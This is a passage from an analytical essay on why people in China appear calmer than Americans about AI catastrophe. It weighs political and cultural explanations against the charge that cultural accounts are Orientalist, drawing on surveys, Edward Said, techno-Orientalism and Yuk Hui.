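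### Public opinion and official statements

The explanations apply to different people. The ratings below are my judgement, and the extinction column is the least certain because there is little Chinese polling on it.

| Explanation | Public hope about AI | Public calm about extinction | Official statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful products and promotion | Fairly strong | Weak | Weak |
| Job prospects | Uncertain | Weak | Weak |
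| Confidence in the state | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Media coverage | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Distance from the frontier | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Suspicion of American motives | Weak | Moderate since September 2026 | Strong |

Media coverage does little to explain what officials and engineers think, because they can read the foreign arguments for themselves. The engineers and safety specialists whom Lin interviewed said they were well aware of existential risks, but they saw loss of control as an American problem for the time being and were more concerned with catching up.

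Official statements also reflect the interests of the people who make them. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the state security minister listed a threat to the political regime among six main risks. VandeHei says the regime worries most about AI turning against it. A government with that priority will watch what people do with AI more closely than what AI might do by itself. It also has a reason to call AI governable, because saying that nobody can control AI would mean admitting that the Communist Party can't.

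Suspicion explains why Beijing refused the American plan better than it explains what Beijing thinks of the danger, because a government that wants limits on AI may still refuse to let a rival set them. Su called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that China would not put at risk for a pause designed by American companies. But Gabriel Wagner, a researcher also quoted by The News International, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume. Thorbecke wrote in a Bloomberg column, reprinted by Jewish World Review, that Xi Jinping was calling for rules based on consensus at a summit in New Delhi the day after Amodei's essay appeared.

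### What changed in 2026

Attitudes in China changed during 2026 in ways that a tradition that changes slowly can't easily explain. Early in the year, Vivian Wang saw more caution: the state news agency announced a coming plan on AI and employment, and Xi warned Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control". Reuters reported that by September the government was drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents. These steps followed the spread of agents that can act on their own, as we would expect if officials were responding to the technology.

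Chinese laboratories have changed too. Thompson writes that experts used to insist that China was not seriously trying to build human-level AI, but are becoming less certain. Chinese researchers now publish more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could manage its own improvement without people. This work seems so far to have made them more ambitious, though it might eventually make them more afraid, since self-improvement is what alarmed the researchers at Anthropic.

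If the fall in concern about jobs is a guide, the public may have become less cautious while officials became more so. A tradition that officials, engineers and the public all share would not by itself explain this difference, but their different situations might. Officials have to deal with the incidents, while most of the public sees the free products.

The evidence has a large gap, however, because the main Chinese polls date from 2025 or earlier and can't show how the public reacted to the Hugging Face attack or the September warnings. Defenders of the cultural explanations can also argue that tradition sets the usual level of fear and events move it up and down. Changes over a few months can't refute that, although they show that the level of fear is not fixed.

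### Where culture and politics overlap

Some of these explanations can't be fully separated from culture. Parents who trust the government to keep AI toys safe may have absorbed a Confucian idea that good rulers look after the people, or they may have noticed that the government punishes companies. Both may be true, and most parents could not say which explains their trust. The chip restrictions are a recent cause of suspicion about American motives, but that suspicion is stronger because schools teach the history of foreign domination. The government runs those schools, promotes AI, and approves the films and books that people call culture.

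Experience can also turn into culture within a family. Vivian Wang quotes the technology writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time. Delivery drones now fly above the grandmother's flat, and to Afra Wang AI looks like another turn of "a wheel that has only ever spun forward". She partly inherited her grandmother's experience of change as a story, and by the next generation it may be hard to distinguish from a tradition.

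Emigration helps a little to separate the effects of upbringing from those of surroundings. Chinese students who move to Canada keep their upbringing but leave behind the censored news, the free apps and a government that can shut AI systems down. Researchers could ask them about AI catastrophe before they leave and again two years later, and compare them with similar students who stayed. If the emigrants became much more worried, their surroundings would be the more likely cause. Little change would point to upbringing, though that includes what they learned at school as well as any Confucian ideas they absorbed.

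## Why do critics call the cultural explanations Orientalist, and how do defenders reply?

Critics call the cultural explanations Orientalist because many of them turn China into a single, unchanging opposite of the West. The complaint applies well to the bolder versions but only partly to careful writers such as Bing Song. Even where it applies, culture may still affect how people in China think about AI catastrophe, since a crude explanation can contain some truth.

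### Said's argument

In *Orientalism* (1978), the Palestinian-American literary scholar Edward Said studied what British, French and American scholars, novelists and officials had written about "the Orient", by which they mostly meant the Middle East. He argued that they had portrayed a single, unchanging Eastern character, mystical and obedient, that lacked the qualities Europeans admired in themselves, such as reason and freedom. Writers learned this picture from earlier writers, so it could persist despite much contact with actual people.

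The picture also helped officials justify colonial rule. Lord Cromer, who effectively governed Egypt from 1883 to 1907, wrote that Europeans reason closely and that the Oriental mind has no taste for accuracy. An official who believed this had an easy answer for anyone who asked why Egyptians didn't govern themselves. Said objected to the way scholars turned their knowledge into a fixed type, then used the type to explain whatever an individual did. He did not think Orientalism was simply a set of lies, and many of the scholars he criticised knew a great deal.

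The pattern Said described is easy to find in writing about Chinese AI, although he wrote little about China, and a nuclear-armed state with a large AI industry is in a very different position from Egypt under Lord Cromer. In Asia Times, Jan Krikke calls the motive behind China's approach to AI "less ideological than civilizational". He attributes moral anxiety and ethical vigilance to the West, and pragmatic ambition and foresight to China. This contrast flatters China, but Said's objection still applies, because a flattering stereotype also leaves no room for an anxious engineer in Shenzhen or a complacent one in San Francisco.

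### Techno-Orientalism and Sinofuturism

Techno-Orientalism means portraying Asia as futuristic, machine-like or at one with its machines. In *Techno-orientalism* (1992), the British media scholars Morley and Robins adapted Said's idea of Orientalism to Japan. Japanese companies had recently bought two Hollywood studios, and Westerners could no longer assume that being modern meant being Western. Some of them coped by imagining the Japanese as advanced but cold, more like robots than people.

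*Technologizing Orientalism*, by Roh, Huang and Niu, also includes images of backwardness. The stories it discusses portray Asians as having either too little technology or too much. One of its earliest examples is Dr Fu Manchu, the villain the British author Sax Rohmer introduced in 1912. Fu Manchu is brilliant, yet he has to kidnap European engineers to make China strong.

Western reactions to DeepSeek in early 2025 combined surprise and alarm. In Urbanomic's *Apology for Western Theory of AI*, the afterword to a book of essays on AI in China, Benjamin Bratton describes Western observers' surprise that a Chinese company could produce a leading open model. They had apparently expected something closer to Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in *The Terminator*, than to a cheap and useful product. In an article from the University of Michigan, the scholar Tara Fickle connects the alarm with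 American fears about surveillance, data harvesting and automation. She thinks Americans saw in China what their own country might become.

Noema's *After The AI Revolution* contains a purer example. The essay starts with concrete differences, such as America's deeper financial reserves and China's subsidised electricity. It then imagines a contrast that doesn't follow from them, in which American science is bathed in blue light and surrounded by a cacophony of voices, while China's AI glows red and turns to regulating everyday life.

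Anyone who holds this image of Chinese people as half machine will find their calm about AI easy to explain, since such people would have little to fear from machines. Few writers would say so outright, but the suggestion that Chinese people accept AI because they never cared much for individual freedom comes close.

The image has also changed quickly. Lozano Méndez (2009), in *Corrientes contemporáneas y diversificación del tecno-orientalismo* ("Contemporary currents and diversification of techno-Orientalism"), found that Western writers associated Japan with a world of robots and China with overpopulation and famine. By 2025 many of them associated China with robots. China's classical texts had not changed in that time, so the image probably follows the news about Chinese technology.

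Sinofuturism, a loose name for the idea that China embodies the future, has a similar origin. In *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction*, Conn argues that Western observers applied the label to China, whereas Afrofuturism grew out of the work of the people it describes. An essay in Positions Politics objects that writers who once placed China in the past now use Sinofuturism to place it in the future, and still treat its people as not quite living in the same present as everyone else.

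Artists have since adopted the label for their own purposes. The Institute of Network Cultures' *China-pilled Fever Dreams and Non-linear Temporality* (2025) quotes *Sinofuturism*, a video essay by Lawrence Lek that tells viewers to copy everything because nothing is sacred. Lek presents an old insult about Chinese copying as a manifesto. A researcher who missed the irony could easily mistake the film for evidence of what Chinese people believe.

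### Treating 1.4 billion people as one mind

When writers generalise, they can slip into treating all Chinese people as if they thought alike, though hardly anyone would defend that view. Song writes that there has been much less panic about AI "in the East than in the West". The East would include Japan, where people are slightly more worried about AI than Americans are.

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) wrote the fullest criticism of this habit, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. (One of the colleagues, Zeng Yi, has since become China's most outspoken scientist on the risk of extinction.) They accept that values differ between cultures, but argue that claims about how these differences show up in practice often depend on unexamined assumptions and lack empirical evidence. "Eastern" and "Western" thought each include many traditions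 that disagree with one another and have changed over time.

Privacy is one of their main examples. Western writers often assume that Chinese people care little about it, yet in November 2019 the Chinese police ministry banned 100 apps for failing to protect personal data. The ban is better evidence of officials' concerns than of the public's, but the students at Tsinghua and Peking universities later put surveillance and loss of privacy first among their concerns about AI. Chinese observers tended to make a similar mistake, treating the West as if it were all the United States, although American and European privacy laws are quite different.

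Western reports on China's social credit system went wrong in a similar way. Many described a single score for every citizen, but the system consisted of separate schemes, and financial institutions gave most of the scores. Anyone who believed there was a single score would have overestimated both the government's reach and the public's docility.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues drew on a workshop of academics who wanted more cooperation between the regions, and people with that aim have a reason to blame misunderstanding rather than real disagreement. They do concede that deep disagreements will remain, such as over how individuals, society and the state should relate to one another. Their remark about missing evidence is also slightly out of date, because psychologists have since measured some of the differences.

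In Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, Zilan Qian writes that people call it hype or a bubble when Americans crowd into AI classes and hackathons, but when Chinese people do much the same, American analysts would rather believe that the Chinese public is different. Qian thinks this habit persists partly because those analysts have come to regard the backlash against AI at home as a strategic weakness, so they see a rival's enthusiasm as a strength.

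Censorship makes the error easier, because a foreigner who reads only what remains online will find more agreement than there is. Vivian Wang's New York Times article, excerpted in the New Savanna blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), describes how posts about self-driving car crashes drew wide attention and then disappeared. State media also compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines.

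### Reading present opinion off ancient texts

In a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a disciple of Confucius meets an old gardener who waters his vegetables by climbing into a well and carrying water up in a jar. The disciple tells him about a lever that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener replies that he knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because people who rely on clever machines end up with machine-like hearts.

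An extract from *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, published by Big Think (2025), answers Song with the *Zhuangzi*'s warning about machines. It points out that she explains Chinese calm by citing schools of thought whose early followers often criticized machines. The book's introduction, Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, adds that writers of the Warring States period (475–221 BC) imagined self-driving carriages and mechanical birds that spied on enemies. These inventions made people worry about destruction beyond human control, which sounds much like the modern fear.

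Chinese tradition also contains plenty of enthusiasm for technology. The Mohists, a school that sided with artisans, attacked the Confucian ideal of handing down old things without making new ones. Shen Kuo, an eleventh-century Confucian, saw no conflict between Confucius and technology. Buddhists were among the first people to use printing, and some Daoists ate metals and crystals, hoping to gain an immortal body. The tradition is so varied that a writer can find an ancient source for almost any opinion that appears in a poll.

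Said noticed the same habit in European travellers, who trusted what they had read about the East over what they found there. Few people infer modern European attitudes from old writings in this way. For example, nobody concludes that Germans today are uneasy about cameras because a nineteenth-century German critic called early photography blasphemous. The critic argued that God made man in his own image and that no machine could capture God's image.

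Readers can make this mistake with recent books too. In a discussion published in the special issue that Conn introduces, the French translator Gwennaël Gaffric says that American media searched Liu Cixin's novels for a "Chinese" way of seeing the future. He calls this an Orientalist confusion between what a book contains and where its author comes from. He also finds it hard to interest French publishers in Chinese novels that don't match their idea of China. Several publishers want dystopias, so French readers may get a gloomier impression of Chinese fiction than readers of hopeful anthologies do.

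This criticism is strongest against the harmony explanation, because its defenders rarely show how a text reached the people whose opinions they are explaining. It is weaker against developmentalism, because its defenders can point to compulsory history lessons.

### Treating the West as normal

The New York Times ran Vivian Wang's article under the headline "Where are China's A.I. Doomers?". Critics say that writers who ask why China has so few doomers, but never why America has so many, treat Western fear as the natural response to AI and any other response as a puzzle for specialists in Chinese culture.

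Polls can partly show how much each country contributes to the gap between Chinese and American views of AI. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, the share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks was about 28 points above the 30-country average, and the American share was at least 14 points below it. Roughly two thirds of the gap therefore comes from unusual Chinese hopefulness and one third from unusual American gloom, so an article that explains only Chinese attitudes leaves a substantial part of the gap unexplained.

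The critics are right that writers should check which country is unusual. On worry, however, it is reasonable to ask why China differs, because in the KPMG and Melbourne survey Americans were about as worried as most other people and Chinese respondents were much less worried.

"The West" is also a vague basis for comparison. Schneider and Yu (2025) call it a contested concept and use it to mean mainly the United States and, to some extent, Western Europe. A writer who means only a few thousand people in the San Francisco area should probably say so.

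### Using culture as an excuse

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warned in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) that people with bad intentions can use respect for local culture to get around ethical demands, by claiming that the culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or holds a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. But he also argues that even human rights, which many people hope will supply universal rules for AI, need an account of cultural values, both to be philosophically complete and to work in practice.

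AI companies could use both kinds of excuse. A Chinese company that hadn't tested a model for loss of control might say that Chinese users want connection with AI and care less about controlling it. That would misrepresent the psychological research, in which Chinese respondents also wanted control, and contradict Xi Jinping's demand that AI stay under human control. An American company could say that a slowdown would be pointless because the Chinese regard machines as companions and will never agree to limits.

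Officials have already talked about China in these terms. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote Kiron Skinner, then a senior planner at the US State Department, who in 2019 described competition with China as a fight with "a really different civilization". She added that the United States would for the first time have a great-power competitor that was "not Caucasian". This overlooked Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Someone who sees the rivalry this way has little reason to find out what Chinese scientists think about the risk of human extinction from AI.

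The legal scholar Cao writes in the *Hastings Law Journal* that critics of universal human rights have exploited psychological studies of how East Asians and Westerners think. The risk of such misuse is a reason to report these studies carefully, but it doesn't make their findings wrong.

Writers who know the danger can still repeat the pattern. Coeckelbergh (2025), a philosopher of technology in Vienna, takes up Wong's argument and insists that cultural difference should not become an excuse. He also thinks politics is now a bigger obstacle to shared rules for AI than culture. Yet to illustrate cultural difference, he contrasts individual privacy in Europe with "collective harmony in East Asia". The contrast does little harm, because he uses it to ask for more sensitivity, but he gives no evidence for it.

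### When Chinese writers make the contrast themselves

People outside the West also describe China as naturally harmonious. Said observed that people in the modern Orient take part in Orientalising themselves, which scholars now call self-Orientalism. Someone who does this accepts the old contrast between East and West but claims that the Eastern side is better, or at least exempt from Western criticism.

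The best-known precedent is the argument over "Asian values" in the 1990s. The philosopher Xiaorong Li, in *“Asian Values” and the Universality of Human Rights*, found it ironic that leaders of newly rich Asian countries were stressing how different Asia was, a century after European scholars had done the same to belittle it. Singapore's ambassador to the United Nations argued that Asia's distinct values justified treating its human rights record as an exception, which was also an example of the excuse Wong later described.

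Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, interpret China's AI policy through the ancient ideals of the sage-king and *datong*, the "Great Union", and conclude that China is pursuing self-actualisation more than global dominance. They may be right that officials use these ideals to justify the policy, but an ideal in a speech is weak evidence of a government's aims. In Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025), an editor at the *People's Daily* reaches a similar conclusion without citing ancient ideals. The editor calls China "clearly a defensive power" and describes Western talk of a Chinese AI threat as hysterical. The editor complains that Americans reduce China to a menace, but then attributes American anxiety to a Cold War mentality and fear of losing the lead.

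The Big Think extract warns that claims of a natural sympathy between Chinese philosophy and AI can serve business interests and national ambitions. For example, a company selling care robots would like its customers to believe that Daoists approve of them. But a claim that suits a company can still be true, and it would be unfair to dismiss Song on these grounds. She published many of the doubts about her explanation herself, and the book behind her essay appeared first in Chinese, so she wasn't writing only for foreigners.

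Chinese state media don't always explain attitudes to AI through tradition, either. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), a short video the state news agency published on 6 September, cites the KPMG figure of 69% and suggests three possible reasons: practical benefits in everyday life, stronger legal safeguards, and a society accustomed to rapid change. The accompanying English text doesn't mention Confucius or harmony, although such references might have appealed to foreign readers.

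The item is a counterexample to the idea that Beijing always presents itself as an ancient civilisation at ease with machines. But it is only one item, and praise for legal safeguards is also praise for the government. Familiarity with rapid change is arguably also a cultural explanation, close to Song's idea that Chinese people accept change more easily. Unlike Song, though, Xinhua didn't trace it to the *Book of Changes*, and most Chinese adults have seen rapid change for themselves.

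### Is fear of AI a Western product?

Some writers instead explain Western fear by Western culture. In Asia Times (2023), Krikke wrote that the fear of AI was "largely a Western phenomenon", virtually absent in Asia, and blamed much of it on science fiction. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, was more tentative in the lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*. He wondered whether slave owners' fear of being overthrown by the people they oppressed was "almost uniquely Judeo-Christian" and now fed the fear of robots.

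Others start from the Book of Revelation and similar texts. An article from the Social Science Research Council draws on Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who compared stories about AI with Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end of the world. In both, a period of upheaval comes before a new paradise. But Geraci's main examples, the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, are enthusiasts who expect AI to free people from ageing bodies. The same religious inheritance would have to explain both Silicon Valley's hopes and its fears, so it is a poor explanation of why one person fears AI and another doesn't.

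In *Uncanny Valets*, the historian Amanda Rees argues that Western fear of robots is partly a fear of the East. Medieval Europeans first encountered elaborate automata as marvels from the East. In about 807 Harun al-Rashid, the caliph of Baghdad, sent Charlemagne a water clock with moving knights, and a later visitor to Byzantium described mechanical lions that roared beside the emperor's throne. Rees also thinks that when Westerners imagine robots taking away their freedom, they draw on an old stereotype of Eastern bureaucracies that crush the individual. If she is right, techno-Orientalism has helped shape Western attitudes to AI as well as Western ideas about Chinese people.

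Rees draws broad contrasts herself, though, between monotheistic cultures that divide humans from everything else and Daoist, Buddhist and Shinto cultures that don't. She then complicates this by noting that the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori first described the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a machine looks almost human.

When applied to whole populations, the mirror claim makes the same mistakes as the explanations it reverses. It attributes a single outlook to hundreds of millions of people and traces that outlook to old scriptures. It also fits the international evidence badly. Nearly all Nigerians are Christian or Muslim, yet Nigeria was the most hopeful country in the KPMG and Melbourne survey. The Gulf states are also monotheistic, and they were far more hopeful than the United States. As for Ito's suggestion, Chinese rulers had good reason to fear the oppressed,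 since a peasant's son led the rebellion that founded the Ming dynasty in 1368.

A narrower version of the cultural explanation could still be true. Christian ideas about the end of the world might have influenced some of the people who first wrote about superintelligence, even if most of them were atheists. Researchers could test this by asking people who work on AI safety about their upbringing and comparing those raised on stories of the apocalypse with those who weren't.

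Even a confirmed result would not show whether the fear is justified. Krikke had already decided that it wasn't, writing in 2023 that every AI system was built for one kind of task and had no will of its own, so any loss of control would be the programmer's fault. He then needed another reason why so many experts were afraid, and he found one in films. Western writers do the same when they treat the danger as obvious and then look to Confucius to explain why Chinese people miss it. In both cases the writer explains a belief by culture after deciding that nobody could hold it for good reasons. Said himself warned against answering Orientalism with an equally crude picture of the West.

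### What defenders can say

The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui gives defenders their most ambitious argument. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he denies that technology means the same thing everywhere. Schneider and Yu quote his claim that there is "no one single technology". In his view, people make and judge tools within a cosmology, a picture of how the universe and moral life fit together. In the Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and they punish him for it, so technology begins with a crime. Hui finds no such rebellion in the Chinese stories, where ancient sages and rulers invent useful things. He also discusses Zhuangzi's Cook Ding, who carves oxen effortlessly by following the natural gaps between the joints and values the Way more than skill.

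If Hui is right, no account of attitudes to AI can be free of culture, and a critic who wants one may be mistaking a Western account for it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks mentioning Chinese thought is Orientalist in itself.

Hui's work is much less useful for explaining the polls, because he thinks China lost most of its own understanding of technology after the Opium Wars, when reformers tried to import Western machines while leaving Chinese thought untouched. Much of his book is about how to recover that understanding. He also regards Sinofuturism as an acceleration of the European project rather than an alternative to it. On his account, an engineer at DeepSeek probably thinks about technology much as an engineer in California does. Lee (2025), in *The Repetition of China*, makes a related point about politics. Chinese scholars joke that the American critic Fredric Jameson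 seems more Marxist than any Marxist in China, and Lee takes the influence of such theorists as a reminder that no cultural essence sets China apart.

Bell's defence is more modest. He calls the Confucian and Marxist traditions "diverse and complex" but says they still have core ethical commitments. That seems right, and denying it would rule out general claims about any tradition. But those commitments leave many questions unsettled. Song and Zhao Tingyang, for example, draw opposite conclusions from the *Book of Changes*.

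Psychologists can reply that a difference between group averages doesn't mean everyone in a group thinks alike. Suppose someone had to guess whether a person was Chinese or European American only from the picture of the self that the person chose in Ge and colleagues' pilot survey. If the answers in each group followed a bell curve, the guess would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The difference is real but too small to be a useful guide to any particular person. The psychologists therefore escape the charge of treating everyone as one mind, as long as journalists report their findings as averages rather than as what "the Chinese think".

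Defenders can also say that calling a claim a stereotype doesn't show that it is false. Many people think of the Dutch as tall, and they are among the tallest people in the world. But if Western writers would have described the Chinese as serene and harmonious whatever the truth was, the popularity of that description is very weak evidence for it. This removes one reason to believe the description, but doesn't give us a reason to believe the opposite.

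### Which charges are about facts?

Critics often present their objections together, which makes it hard to see what evidence could answer them.

| Charge | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone in China as one mind | Empirical | National samples that show how much opinion varies by age, region and education |
| Reads opinion off ancient texts | Empirical | Evidence that people who know or practise a tradition fear AI less than similar people who don't |
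| Takes the West as normal | Mostly empirical | Comparisons with many countries, to see which ones are unusual |
| Uses culture to excuse or dismiss | Moral | A change in how people use the explanation, whatever the surveys find |

The evidence so far supports the critics' empirical objections to sweeping versions of the harmony explanation. But several surveys support the claim that Chinese respondents are on average more hopeful and less worried, and the objections mostly fail against it.

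The moral charge doesn't depend on these results. *A preliminary consequential evaluation of the roles of cultures*, a paper on human rights, argues that even a correct interpretation of Confucian values would not justify the conclusions that Bell and others want to draw in their work on Confucian harmony, and that we should judge rights by their consequences. By the same reasoning, proof that a Confucian upbringing makes people calm about superintelligence would explain their calm without showing whether it was wise.

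They also wouldn't have shown that China and the United States can't agree on rules. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point out that people can support the same rule for different reasons. Buddhists and Western liberals disagree about how special human beings are, yet both can defend human rights. Wong had objected in 2009 that norms with such mixed support may become too thin to mean anything. That is a fair worry about a word like "harmony" in a list of principles, but less so about a specific rule, such as a requirement that people can always shut an AI system down. A party official might want that rule to protect social stability and a researcher at Anthropic might want it to prevent extinction, but inspectors could check both countries' systems in the same way.
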